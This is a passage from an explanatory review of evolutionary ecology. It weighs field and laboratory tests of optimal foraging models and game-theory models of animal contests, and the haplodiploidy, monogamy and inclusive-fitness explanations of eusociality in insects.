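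Some of the errors were large. On average, bluegill sunfish in ponds stayed in a patch between 4% and 157% longer than predicted. Blue jays lingered in patches that had no food. Other predictions succeeded, including in a laboratory study where 11 of 12 starlings matched the predicted times.

Stephens (2008), however, called the evidence that animals follow the theorem "a resounding and quite impressive yes", citing work on more than 60 species. His two sources were Nonacs's review and the book *Foraging Theory* (1986), by Stephens and Krebs. The two verdicts are compatible, because Nonacs accepts that many studies, including those listed in the 1986 book, support the theorem qualitatively. Animals prefer richer patches, and their time in a patch depends on its quality. That time mostly changes in the direction the theorem predicts, but its length usually differs from the prediction.

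If the errors came only from imprecise measurements or simplified assumptions, animals should leave too early about as often as too late. Nonacs therefore argued that the theorem omits something important, perhaps the danger of being eaten and the animal's condition, such as how hungry it is.

Nonacs tested this idea by simulating animals that hunted for prey in patches with 20 hiding places. A predator lay in wait in some patches, so the longer an animal had survived in a patch, the safer the patch probably was. Every move to another patch carried a 5% risk of death. In these conditions the best strategy was to move less often than the theorem predicts. When survival was all that counted, animals that followed the theorem did only 21% as well as those using the best strategy. When he removed the danger of travelling and made the risk within patches constant, animals that followed the theorem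 did 98% as well.

The simulation shows that danger could explain why animals stay too long, but Nonacs chose its risk levels rather than measuring them in the species he reviewed. Pigeons also stayed too long in laboratories, where there were no predators. Danger can explain this only if the pigeons still followed habits suited to the wild.

Animals may stay too long partly because it reduces their intake less than leaving too early does. In the example with a four-minute journey, an animal that stays two minutes too long loses 2% of its intake, while one that leaves two minutes early loses nearly 6%. An animal that can't time its visits precisely would therefore do better to err towards staying longer.

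### Prey that move and hide

A 2001 review by Andrew Sih and B. Christensen, *Optimal diet theory*, found that the prey-choice model worked well for animals that eat immobile prey, such as seeds or clams, but often failed for animals that eat mobile prey. Their explanation was that mobile prey can hide or escape, so a predator's diet may depend more on what it finds and catches than on what it prefers. The model takes encounter rates as given and predicts only the predator's choices.

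Redshanks, wading birds that pull worms out of mud, show how misleading an apparent fit with theory can be. In 1977 John Goss-Custard published an early field test of the prey-choice model, based on three winters of observations at 16 mudflats in England and Wales. The birds seemed to take small worms mainly where large ones were scarce. A simulation indicated that ignoring small worms when large ones were abundant maximized the birds' intake, as the theory required.

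Almost fifty years later, Goss-Custard and colleagues reanalyzed the same observations, using 107 daily averages instead of 16 weekly ones. A simple analysis gave the original result. But when they accounted for the season, the temperature and the state of the tide, the relationship reversed, and birds that ate more large worms also ate more small ones. These conditions affect how active the worms are and how near they come to the surface, so a redshank's diet can change even if its preferences stay the same.

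The original study had also treated two species of worm as a single food. In the new analysis, redshanks fed faster where ragworms were more common but more slowly where catworms were more common. Catworms eat ragworms, and Goss-Custard and colleagues suggest that ragworms avoid them by moving deeper into the mud, beyond the reach of the redshank's 4 cm bill.

They now call the success of the 1977 field test spurious, so the test no longer counts in the theory's favour. This doesn't show that redshanks choose badly, and captive redshanks did respond to small prey according to how common large prey was.

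Goss-Custard and colleagues still find it useful to assume that shorebirds maximize their intake, provided that feeding faster doesn't endanger the bird. Oystercatchers, for example, usually reject large cockles, even though these are potentially the most profitable, because opening them can damage the bill.

### Can a foraging model fail?

In an early review, *Optimal foraging* (1977), Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov concluded that the available data supported the simple models reasonably well. Ten years later, critics argued that researchers had never really tested the theory in ways that could refute it. Russell Gray, in "Faith and Foraging" (1987), charged them with taking optimality on faith and explaining away the failures. Pierce and Ollason went further, writing that there was not yet any evidence for any optimization model of foraging.

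Pierce and Ollason's best example is an experiment that Richard Cowie published in 1977. Cowie hid mealworms in pots of sawdust in an aviary and varied how long great tits had to travel between the pots. The birds stayed at each pot longer than he had predicted. When he allowed for a difference between the energy used in searching and in travelling, his predictions no longer differed significantly from the data, and he concluded that the birds foraged optimally. Pierce and Ollason objected that he should have measured the energy used in each activity first. They were right, by the same standard that applies to an assumed disadvantage of laying eggs.

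Researchers also have some freedom in how they describe an animal's surroundings. Dunning (1988), in *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models*, noted that bumblebee studies treating each flower as a patch often support the models, but studies at the next scale up, within a whole flower head, rarely do.

Pierce and Ollason thought a more fundamental objection was that feeding isn't a separate activity, because the same traits affect how well an animal feeds and how well it avoids predators. The traits that are best for one will rarely be best for the other, so they saw no reason to expect an animal to feed at the maximum rate. Werner had developed his model of prey size in his 1972 thesis, *On the Breadth of Diet in Fishes*, where he already warned that animals probably feed efficiently only as far as other needs allow.

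This is a good objection to using energy alone as the currency, but a model can also include danger. One rule that includes it is that an animal should feed where its risk of death is lowest relative to its growth. The vole in the first section roughly followed this rule when it chose the wood. Nonacs reports that the rule has accurately predicted where the young of several fish species feed.

Pierce and Ollason's claim that optimal foraging models are untestable is too strong. They argued that the reasoning is circular because nobody can identify what matters to an animal without watching it feed. But a researcher can time how long a fish takes to swallow a water flea without assuming anything about what the fish maximizes, and can then predict its choices at an abundance of water fleas it has not yet encountered. The great tit experiment could also have refuted the prediction that the abundance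 of poor prey doesn't affect the birds' choices.

Stephen Stearns and Paul Schmid-Hempel replied to Pierce and Ollason in the same issue. Pierce and Ollason had listed their objections from most to least important, and Stearns and Schmid-Hempel accepted only some near the end of the list, which concerned problems with analyzing foraging behaviour. They argued that modellers already had a more sophisticated view of the limits on evolution than the critics thought, and that many of the objections would apply to theory in any science.

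Some biologists proposed "satisficing" as an alternative, the idea that animals settle for food that is good enough. Nonacs and Dill replied in 1993 that this idea makes no testable predictions. Unless a researcher can say in advance how much is enough, almost any feeding rate counts as good enough.

The marginal value theorem made a numerical prediction that researchers could test. Its errors were consistently in the same direction, which led researchers to include danger and hunger in newer models. Bernard Roitberg used one of these models to study fruit flies that lay eggs in hawthorn fruit. He predicted that flies that overestimate how quickly they will find the next tree should be more common than flies that underestimate it, and observations of wild flies confirmed this. But Nonacs acknowledges that such models are unlikely to give predictions as general as the theorem's. To use one,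 a biologist may need to know how the local predators hunt, how hungry the animal is, and what else it is looking for besides food.

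## Do animals fight and seek mates as game theory predicts?

The foraging models in the previous section mostly treat the food supply as fixed. In a fight or a competition for mates, the payoff depends on what rivals do, so biologists use game theory instead. Some field tests have closely matched these models' numerical predictions, but later work overturned other apparent successes.

### The Hawk–Dove game

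The best-known model of animal fighting has two strategies. A Hawk attacks and keeps fighting until it wins or suffers an injury. A Dove only displays, and retreats if its opponent attacks. The prize is worth V and an injury costs C. Two Hawks are equally likely to win, as are two Doves. With a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 5, the average payoffs to the animal named on the left are:

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
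|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −1.5 | V = 2 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 1 |

A lone Hawk among Doves gets 2 while the Doves get 1, so Hawks spread. A lone Dove among Hawks gets 0 while the Hawks average −1.5, so Doves spread too. If p is the share of Hawks, a Hawk averages −1.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − 3.5p, and a Dove averages 1 − p. These are equal when p = 0.4. In general, the stable share of Hawks is V/C, where V is the value of the prize and C is the harm from an injury, as long as C is greater than V.

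The game is consistent with either 40% of the animals always playing Hawk or every animal playing Hawk in 40% of its contests. The second version is a mixed strategy, and it meets the definition of an ESS. Hawk and Dove each average 0.6 against it, the same as it averages against itself. But it does better against each of them than they do against themselves. It averages −0.6 against Hawks, who average −1.5 against each other, and 1.4 against Doves, who average 1 against each other.

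This two-strategy game came after Maynard Smith and Price's 1973 paper, though many accounts attribute it to them. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, point out that the attribution isn't strictly correct, because the paper simulated the five strategies described in the first section. The paper and the later game both address why some animals hold back when they fight. In many snake species, males wrestle each other without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but don't attack an opponent that turns away and exposes its side.

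The Austrian ethologist Konrad Lorenz argued that animals limit their aggression to avoid endangering the survival of their species. Maynard Smith and Price objected that this relies on selection between groups, which is effective only in rather special circumstances. In the Hawk–Dove game, restraint can benefit the individual. With random pairing, only 16% of contests are between two Hawks, so most end without injury even though no animal is acting to protect the species. The average payoff is 0.6, lower than the 1 that a population of only Doves would get.

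### When fights turn deadly

The same reasoning predicts that restraint should disappear when retreating unharmed lowers an animal's payoff as much as a serious injury does. In the 1973 simulation, Hawk became the stable strategy under this condition. Maynard Smith and Price compared this to a species in which an animal's entire reproductive success depends on a single battle.

Observations agree with this prediction. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death, because at most one of them can inherit the colony. Male fig wasps injure each other more severely in species where fewer females emerge from each fig. Leimar and McNamara conclude that the danger of fights depends mainly on the loser's chances of reproducing later in life, whereas the 1973 paper had put more weight on the threat of retaliation. The theory predicts only the direction of the effect, not its size, but the prediction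 holds in very different animals.

The strategies Hawk and Dove describe most real fighters poorly, because most animals assess their opponent before fighting. Red deer stags roar at each other, then walk side by side, and lock antlers only if neither has given way. A stag's roar reliably indicates his size or strength. A model that lacks the strategy "fight only if you are stronger" can't predict this behavior.

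Early game theorists also predicted that threats shouldn't reveal how determined an animal is, because animals would gain by bluffing and opponents would stop believing the signal. Magnus Enquist later showed that honest threats can be stable if a bluffer risks an attack from a determined opponent. Birds that are more motivated do tend to use stronger threats, according to Leimar and McNamara. The two models gave opposite predictions because they were built on different assumptions about the risks of bluffing.

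### Dung flies

Yellow dung flies gather at fresh cow dung, where the females lay their eggs. A male mates with a female and then guards her while she lays. She usually carries sperm from earlier matings, but the last male fertilizes about 80% of her eggs on average. The longer he mates, the more eggs he fertilizes, but each extra minute adds fewer than the last and takes time he could spend looking for another female.

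How long a male dung fly should mate is the same kind of problem as when an animal should leave a patch of food, with eggs in place of food. The British biologist Geoff Parker interrupted matings to measure how the share of eggs a male fertilises rises with mating time, and used field data to estimate how long a male spends finding and guarding a female. *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020) reports that the marginal value theorem predicted a mating time of 42 minutes, while the observed time was around 36 minutes. A version of the model that allowed for the behaviour of other males gave nearly the same prediction.

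The prediction was therefore about 17% too high. The flies stop too early, unlike foraging animals, which usually stay too long. Stopping early probably reduces a male's fertilization rate only slightly. Suppose he needs 150 minutes to find and guard each female, and his share of the eggs approaches its maximum exponentially with copulation time, at a rate that makes 42 minutes the best duration. Stopping at 36 minutes then lowers his fertilization rate by about 0.7%.

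Later work tested the theory on differences between males. Small males transfer sperm more slowly and take longer to find a female they can keep, so the theory predicts that they mate for longer, and they do. The first model of this effect fitted well except for very small males, whose matings were much shorter than it predicted. The model assumed that a male's sperm pushed rival sperm directly out of the female's storage organs. Studies of tissue and labelled sperm showed that the sperm enter a different chamber first and that the female then moves them into storage. A simulation that used this route and measured values predicted mating times close to those observed for males of all natural sizes.

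The researchers revised that model after it had failed, but they had evidence for the new route besides the mating times. Matings away from dung are weaker evidence for the theory, because either shorter or longer matings would have fitted some version of it. They should be shorter if all males meet virgin females equally often at dung and away from it, but probably longer if some males specialize in searching away from dung. In an experiment, matings without dung present lasted 10% longer.

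### Speckled wood butterflies

Animals might avoid fighting altogether by using ownership to decide who wins. A third strategy, "Bourgeois", plays Hawk when it owns the territory and Dove when it intrudes. If every animal is the owner in half its contests, Bourgeois players average 1 against each other under the payoffs above, because they never fight. A Hawk among them averages 0.25 and a Dove 0.5, so Bourgeois is an ESS.

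The mixture of 40% Hawk is no longer stable once Bourgeois is available. While Bourgeois players are rare, they and the mixture both average 0.6. But Bourgeois players get 1 against each other, while the mixture averages only 0.4 against them, so Bourgeois takes over once drift has made its players common enough to meet. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, concluded that a mixed strategy is likely to be stable in contests where the two sides are alike. They also showed that ownership could settle a contest even if owners were no better at fighting.

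In the summer of 1976, Nick Davies watched male speckled wood butterflies in Wytham Woods. The males perched in patches of sunlight on the woodland floor and chased off other males in spiral flights that lasted a few seconds. Davies netted an owner, waited for another male to settle in its place, and then released the first one. The newcomer won every time, even if it had been there for only a minute or two. In five cases he slipped a second male into an occupied sunspot without the owner noticing. When the two males met, they fought far longer than usual.

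Theorists welcomed Davies's 1978 paper as an example of ownership settling a contest by convention. In an interview for Sridhar (2018), *Revisiting Davies 1978*, Davies said that he hadn't known about the theory when he did the fieldwork and had adopted its explanation too quickly. The opposite rule, that the intruder always wins, gives the same payoffs and is just as stable in the model. Davies called that outcome crazy, because intruders would keep displacing owners and no animal would hold on to a territory.

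Later studies also contradicted the result itself. Per-Olof Wickman and Christer Wiklund found in 1983 that owners who left a sunspot usually won it back from a newcomer. Other researchers suggested that the warmer male wins, which would explain why a butterfly that had been sitting in a net lost. In *Residency effects in animal contests* (2004), Kemp and Wiklund reported experiments on two populations that ruled out both the ownership rule and body temperature. They think that more aggressive males end up with the territories, and that each win makes a male more likely to win again.

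The butterflies' chases may not be contests. Takeuchi (2016), in *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?*, argues that males can't reliably tell the sex of another butterfly in flight. Two males may chase each other because each is treating the other as a possible mate, until one gives up. This explanation can account for many of the same data as the contest models, so the two are hard to tell apart.

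Holding a sunspot seems to help a male butterfly mate. In *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007) let virgin females choose between two males in a large enclosure with one sunspot, and the resident male got about twice as many matings. But according to Takeuchi, nobody had measured how much fitness a contest takes from a butterfly, which has no weapons. Without that measurement, we can't use the Hawk–Dove game to predict whether butterflies should avoid fights.

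Maynard Smith and Price had proposed another model for contests without weapons, in which the animal that persists longer wins. No fixed limit on persistence is stable, because a rival with a slightly higher limit would always win. The stable strategy is to vary the limit at random. If the prize is worth v, the chance that an animal will accept a fitness loss greater than m is e^(−m/v), so it should be ready to lose more than the prize is worth in about 37% of contests. Researchers have often applied models of this type to butterflies. Takeuchi objects that these models assume a male can inflict losses on a rival that isn't displaying, which nobody has shown for butterflies.

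### Digger wasps

A female great golden digger wasp digs a burrow, stocks it with paralysed katydids, lays an egg on them and seals the entrance. Sometimes two females use the same burrow. They fight whenever they meet, and only one lays an egg there. Jane Brockmann had recorded almost everything the females did in two North American populations, so she could work out how much time each wasp spent on each activity. She, Alan Grafen and Richard Dawkins used these records to test two models in *Evolutionarily stable nesting strategy in a digger wasp* (1979).

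In the first model, some wasps start burrows and others join them. Founders benefit from being joined, and at equilibrium founders and joiners do equally well. The data decisively contradicted this model.

The second model assumes that a wasp either digs a burrow or enters an existing one. Diggers often abandon their burrows, for example when conditions inside become temporarily unsuitable, so a wasp that enters one can avoid the work of digging. But she can't tell whether a burrow is abandoned or still in use, and two wasps share a burrow only when she guesses wrong. In a note reproduced in Quotables' *selfish gene menagerie* (2018), Dawkins explains why the two strategies should balance. Entering is more successful when most wasps dig, because there are plenty of empty burrows, but as more wasps enter, empty burrows become scarce and digging becomes more successful.

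The second model fitted the New Hampshire population very well but didn't fit the Michigan one. In New Hampshire, the evidence also suggested that each wasp sometimes dug and sometimes entered, rather than specializing. The first model had failed because it treated the wrong choice as the one selection acts on. The second model's success is somewhat less impressive because the researchers had two models and two populations, which gave them more chances to find a match.

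According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Brockmann and her colleagues could only conjecture that the Michigan population didn't fit the prediction because wasps arriving from elsewhere had brought in genes suited to other conditions. The same conjecture could explain any population that doesn't fit, so it needs independent evidence.

### Funnel-web spiders

Peter Hammerstein and Susan Riechert found a similar result in the desert spider *Agelenopsis aperta*, but with better evidence for the explanation. These spiders fight over places to build their webs. A good site is worth a serious fight in dry grassland, where prey is scarce. The spiders should be less aggressive in woodland along streams, where prey is plentiful.

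Hammerstein and Riechert's model closely matched the behavior of the grassland spiders but not that of the streamside spiders, some of which were aggressive like those in the surrounding dry country. Hammerstein and Riechert suggested that gene flow, the arrival of genes from other populations, had kept the streamside spiders from adapting fully. *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* calls this plausible because later studies found genetic differences between the two kinds of spider and signs of high gene flow into the streamside population.

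Even a small amount of immigration can have a large effect. Suppose spiders breed true, and that by the stream an aggressive spider leaves a fraction s fewer offspring than a gentle one. If aggressive immigrants make up a fraction m of each generation, the share of aggressive spiders settles at

m/s,

as long as m is smaller than s. With a 5% disadvantage and 2% immigrants, 40% of the streamside spiders will be aggressive. If immigrants make up 5% or more, the gentle type disappears, although selection favours it throughout. A biologist could measure the costs and benefits by the stream perfectly and still predict the spiders' behaviour wrongly.

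### Lizards that take turns

Male side-blotched lizards come in three types with different throat colours. Orange males are aggressive and hold large territories with several females. Blue males hold smaller territories and guard their mates closely. Yellow males have no territory, but they look like females and sneak matings. Orange males can take females from blue ones, yellow males can slip past orange ones, and blue males are vigilant enough to keep yellow ones out.

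Each type therefore does well when the type it beats is common, and as it spreads, the type that beats it begins to do well. In 1996, Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported this pattern in a Californian population. Over about six years, each colour was the most common in turn, and a model based on the males' measured success with females predicted such cycles. Six years covers only about one full cycle, though. Biologists have since found populations that have lost one or more of the types, so the cycle doesn't always preserve all three.

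The long-term result depends on how much each type gains and loses, as well as on which type beats which. Suppose a male gains b from meeting the type he beats, loses a to the type that beats him, and gets nothing from meeting his own type. A strategy that plays all three types equally often averages (b − a)/3 against any one of them, and each type averages 0 against itself. If b is larger than a, the equal mixture is an ESS, and swings in the types' frequencies tend to die down. If a is larger, the game has no ESS, and the swings grow until one of the types is so rare that chance may eliminate it.

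### More than one outcome, or none

Some other games lack a stable strategy too. *Beating your Neighbor to the Berry Patch* (Rogers, 2021) models foragers competing for a resource that improves with time, such as ripening fruit. A forager who waits risks losing the fruit to a rival. The game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, meaning a strategy that no alternative can outperform when everyone else uses it. But this equilibrium isn't an ESS, because some alternatives that do equally well against it can spread.

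More often, a game has too many stable outcomes. The best-studied example is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. In any single round, each does better by refusing, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. Robert Axelrod held two computer tournaments of this game, and both were won by "tit-for-tat", a strategy that cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move.

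Tit-for-tat isn't an ESS, although many people concluded that evolution should favour it. Players that always cooperate can spread among tit-for-tat players by drift, as Mice can among Retaliators. Leimar and McNamara report that the game has many fairly simple ESSs if players sometimes make mistakes. One is "win–stay, lose–shift", which repeats a choice that turned out well and changes one that didn't. The ESS a population reaches can depend on where it starts, so selection can favour different behaviour in two populations that face the same payoffs.

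It is also unclear how many animals play this game. Small fish called sticklebacks sometimes approach a predator in pairs, apparently to find out how dangerous it is, and one experiment seemed to show them using tit-for-tat. Researchers still dispute whether the fish's payoffs match a Prisoner's Dilemma. Captive blue jays didn't learn to cooperate when their food rewards matched that game's payoffs, but they did when cooperating got them more food whatever their partner did.

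## Does close kinship between sisters explain insect societies?

In an ant colony, most females never reproduce. They feed the queen's young, and many die while foraging or defending the nest. Darwin at first thought sterile workers might be fatal to his theory, because an animal with no offspring can't pass on its traits. He answered that selection can act on whole families, and Hamilton's rule for when selection favours helping relatives (rb > c) made that answer precise.

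A species is eusocial if its members raise young together, at least two generations overlap, and some individuals are sterile or nearly so. In *Haplodiploidy and the Evolution of the Social Insects*, Trivers and Hare (1976) counted more than 11 independent origins of eusociality among ants, bees and wasps, but only one among insects with ordinary two-parent inheritance, the termites. Hamilton's earlier suggestion that haplodiploidy explains this difference is called the haplodiploidy hypothesis.

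### Sisters and brothers

Suppose a queen has mated once. Each of her daughters gets half of her genes from her father and half from her mother. The father has a single set of chromosomes, so all his sperm are identical and his daughters share everything they get from him. They share a gene from their mother with a probability of 1/2. The relatedness between full sisters is therefore

(1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4.

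A brother has no father, so he shares none of his sister's paternal genes. Her relatedness to him is

(1/2 × 0) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 1/4.

A female is related to her sons and daughters by 1/2. So it seems she should prefer raising a sister to raising a daughter. The hypothesis also seemed to explain why ant, bee and wasp workers are always female, since a male is related by 1/2 to his siblings but by 1 to his daughters.

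The argument is flawed because colonies also raise brothers. If a worker raises equal numbers of sisters and brothers, her average relatedness to them is (3/4 + 1/4)/2 = 1/2. This equals her relatedness to her own young and the relatedness between full siblings in a species without haplodiploidy. Trivers and Hare concluded that haplodiploidy alone gives no advantage to helping.

At first, raising only sisters would be worth 50% more to a worker than raising her own young. But if many workers do this, males become scarce and, by Fisher's argument, more valuable. Suppose the population produces three females for every male, at the same cost each, so that the average male has three times as many offspring as the average female. A sister is then worth 3/4 to the worker, and a brother is worth 3 × 1/4, which is also 3/4. If she instead had three daughters and a son of her own, they would be worth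 an average of (3 × 1/2 + 3/2)/4 = 3/4 each. The advantage of helping has disappeared again, as *Extended haplodiploidy hypothesis* explains. She would do better still by leaving to raise only sons, worth 3/2 each.

### Workers against queens

Trivers and Hare used the same arithmetic to predict a conflict between workers and their queen. Workers gain from shifting food towards their sisters until the colonies in a population invest three times as much in females as in males. The queen is equally related to her sons and daughters, so she gains from equal investment. The actual ratio should therefore show who controls it. Ant workers feed the larvae and usually outnumber the queen by hundreds to one, so Trivers and Hare expected the workers to control the ratio.

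They tested this with existing counts of males and young queens from excavated nests, multiplying the numbers by the dry weight of each sex.

| Group | Predicted investment, female to male | Average found |
|---|---|---|
| Ants with one queen per colony (21 species) | 3:1 | 3.45:1 |
| Slave-making ants (2 species) | 1:1 | 1.00:1 |
| Solitary bees and wasps, natural nests | 1:1 | 1.07:1 |
| Termites (9 species) | 1:1 | 1.62:1 |

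Part of the test uses slave-making ants, which steal young from the nests of other species. The captives grow up to raise the slave-makers' brood. They aren't related to that brood and gain nothing by favouring either sex, so the slave-making queen should get the equal investment in males and females that suits her. One of the captive species invests about three times as much in females as in males in its own nests.

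The average makes the match for single-queen ants look more exact than it is. Individual species ranged from 1.57:1 to 8.88:1, and weight is an imperfect measure of the resources needed to raise an ant. Trivers and Hare cited a physiological study suggesting that a young queen takes about three-quarters of the resources her weight implies, which would lower the average to about 2.6:1. Solitary species gave different results in artificial nests, where investment by weight was 2.11:1 for bees and 1.92:1 for wasps, although estimates based on cell size were closer to equality. A parasitic bee that takes over bumblebee nests invested about 2:1, when its queen should have favored 1:1.

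Alexander and Sherman (1977), in *Local Mate Competition and Parental Investment in Social Insects*, offered another explanation, local mate competition, which would lead queens to favour daughters too. They pointed to ants with ratios well above 3:1 and to a surplus of females in termites and in bees and wasps without workers. The workers' preference for sisters could not explain any of these cases.

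In the chapter of *The Ants* (1990) on the origin of workers, Hölldobler and Wilson answer that most ants mate in swarms drawn from many colonies, where brothers rarely compete for mates. They also report a larger analysis that Nonacs published in 1986, in which males received 28% of the investment in single-queen species (25% was predicted), 52% in species with several queens (close to 50% was predicted) and 52% in parasitic species (50% was predicted).

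These comparisons between species could have other explanations. For instance, when a colony has several queens, its workers are less closely related to the young females, which favours investment in sons. But daughters in such species often stay and compete with each other for resources, which has the same effect.

### Colonies with different fathers

A better test compares colonies within one population. If a queen mates with several males, many of her daughters are only half-sisters, while the workers' relatedness to their brothers stays at 1/4. The table assumes each male fathers an equal share of the daughters.

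| Queen's mates | Relatedness to sisters | Average relatedness to siblings, half of them brothers | Workers' preferred investment, female to male |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 3:1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 2:1 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.275 | 1.2:1 |
| Very many | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1:1 |

Suppose that half the queens in a population mated once and half mated twice, and that the population invests 2.5 times as much in females as in males. Males then leave 2.5 times as many offspring per unit of food as females do. Where the queen mated once, a unit of food is worth 0.75 to a worker if she spends it on sisters and 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625 if she spends it on brothers. Where the queen mated twice, the values are 0.5 and 0.625. So workers should raise only females if their queen mated once and only males if she mated twice. Jacobus Boomsma and Alan Grafen worked out this theory of "split sex ratios" in 1990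 and 1991. Queens are equally related to their sons and daughters in every colony, so if queens controlled the sex ratio, there would be no reason for such a split.

Meunier, West and Chapuisat (2008), in *Split sex ratios in the social Hymenoptera*, note that 19 of the 25 species or populations studied by then showed the predicted pattern. In the seven species with suitable data, they found that differences in relatedness explained 20.9% of the variation in investment between colonies. The correlation ranged from about zero in one ant species to 0.79 in a sweat bee. Differences in the number of queens explained 5% of the variation across 15 species, but this was no longer significant after correcting for studies that may have gone unpublished.

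They call 20.9% a success because the average study in ecology and evolution explains only 3.6% of the variation. But about four-fifths of the variation is still unexplained, so someone who knew only how many times a queen had mated would often be wrong about her colony.

The evidence that relatedness is the cause goes beyond the correlation. *Sex investment ratios in eusocial Hymenoptera support inclusive fitness theory* (Bourke, 2015) cites two studies in which researchers altered the relatedness within colonies and investment shifted in the predicted direction. In some ant species, workers also kill male larvae in the colonies where the theory predicts they will favour sisters.

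A related prediction failed. Workers can lay unfertilized eggs, which become males. If the queen mated once, a worker is more closely related to another worker's son (3/8) than to the queen's son (1/4), so she should let other workers lay. If the queen mated more than twice, a worker is on average more closely related to the queen's sons, so workers should stop each other from laying. But *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, a survey of 50 species, found no significant link between the colony's family structure and the share of males that workers produced. The trend was opposite to the prediction, and in more than 90% of species workers produced no more than half of the males.

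Hamilton's rule has three terms, and this prediction was based only on relatedness. If laying eggs takes workers away from other tasks, the harm to the colony may outweigh their closer relatedness to nephews. The sex ratio is an easier case because a worker uses the same food to raise either sex, so applying the theory doesn't require separately measuring how much helping reduces her own reproduction.

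### Why the haplodiploidy hypothesis declined

The count of eusocial origins that had made the hypothesis attractive changed as biologists discovered more eusocial animals. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* (2015) puts the total at roughly 10 to 20, with about half in species that aren't haplodiploid. Naked mole-rats, for example, are eusocial but diploid. Termites have large colonies with workers, even though termite siblings are related by 1/2 whatever their sex, as *Termites, hemimetabolous diploid white ants?* explains. Most haplodiploid species also have no workers.

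Workers are all female in ants, bees and wasps but include both sexes in termites, a difference that at first looked like further support for the hypothesis. A simpler explanation is that mothers already did the parental care in the solitary ancestors of ants, bees and wasps. *Gene dynamics of haplodiploidy favor eusociality in the Hymenoptera* accepts that this may be why the workers are all female, but proposes a new way for haplodiploidy to favour helping. *Extended haplodiploidy hypothesis* proposes another, based on the workers' ability to change the sex ratio. Few researchers defend the original argument that sisters help because they share three-quarters of their genes.

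Queens with many mates are a more serious problem, because they undermine any explanation based on close relatedness. When a queen has very many mates, a worker's average relatedness to her siblings is only 1/4, so she would have to raise two extra siblings to make up for each offspring she gives up.

### Monogamy

Boomsma's monogamy hypothesis starts from the same average relatedness of 1/2 between siblings that had disproved the older idea. If a mother mates with one male for life, her daughter is as closely related to the average sibling as to her own young, with or without haplodiploidy. Natural selection then favors helping if the daughter can raise even slightly more siblings than offspring. If the mother has two mates, the daughter must raise a third more siblings than offspring. A small but lasting advantage in efficiency, such as a safer nest, could therefore lead to sterile workers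 under monogamy but not otherwise.

The hypothesis predicts that eusociality began in species whose females mated once, even if females in descendant species now mate with several males. In 2008 William Hughes and colleagues reconstructed the mating habits of the ancestors of eight eusocial groups of bees, wasps and ants. They concluded that females had mated once in all eight. Queens with many mates appeared only later, as Trivers and Hare had suspected in 1976.

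Eight out of eight is good evidence, but it is weaker if single mating was also common among solitary bees and wasps. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* argues that the pattern may merely reflect common ancestry, and reports no consistent effect of monogamy in a mathematical model of worker sterility. Davies and Gardner (2018) re-examined that model in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, allowing for genes that make workers only partly sterile, and concluded that monogamy does favour sterility.

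More recent models suggest that monogamy helps eusociality evolve but is not strictly necessary. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* (2025) found that eusociality could evolve even when queens mate two or three times, if colonies grow fast enough. But at the growth rate measured in a paper wasp, it could evolve only if queens mate once. In *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, Boomsma (2025) objects that another model, in which mothers underfeed some daughters, describes situations that have never occurred in nature.

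### The dispute over inclusive fitness

In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson argued in *Nature* that inclusive fitness is of little use for explaining eusociality. Wilson's involvement attracted attention because twenty years earlier he and Hölldobler had cautiously sided with kin selection (selection through effects on relatives). One of the replies, *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality* (Abbot, Abe and colleagues, 2011), argued that the critics had misunderstood the theory and misrepresented the evidence for it. In *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, Woodford (2019) counts 137 signatories to that reply. That number shows how many biologists rely on inclusive fitness, but it has no bearing on whether the critics were right.

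Part of the dispute is about mathematics. The critics said that inclusive fitness works only under restrictive assumptions, such as costs and benefits that add up, and that biologists should model the spread of genes directly. They are right about the simplest form of Hamilton's rule, in which b and c are fixed. Defenders use a more general form in which b and c are averages across the population. That form covers far more cases, but b and c may then change as the gene spreads, which makes the rule less useful for forecasting. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, proposes to settle this with a set of nested rules. The simple ones apply when effects add up, and others contain extra terms for more complicated interactions.

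The claims about biology have fared worse. The 2010 paper concluded, from a model in which daughters either leave or stay to help their mother, that relatedness doesn't drive the evolution of eusociality. Liao, Rong and Queller (2015), in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, reproduced the model's results and then changed its assumptions one at a time. They pointed out that helpers in the model always stay with their own mother, so relatedness is always high. When they allowed lower relatedness, the results changed greatly.

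Nowak and Allen (2015) replied in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution of Eusociality* that these additions were hypothetical and irrelevant to real insects. According to *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?* (Queller, Rong and Liao, 2015), Nowak and Allen also explained that the 2010 paper had meant only that, when relatedness is high and constant, other factors decide which species become eusocial. Kin selection theorists had never denied this, since it follows from Hamilton's rule.

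Wilson and Nowak proposed another explanation for the surplus investment in female ants. Since most ants mate only once, they argued, a colony wastes food if it produces more males than there are females to mate with. It should therefore produce equal numbers, and because young queens are much heavier than males, most of the investment goes to females. Bourke objects that this contradicts Fisher's argument, which depends on how many offspring the average son has, not on how many sons die unmated. The prediction of equal numbers also fits the data badly. In Trivers and Hare's ants, the number of males per female varied about twentyfold between species and was higher where males were relatively small.

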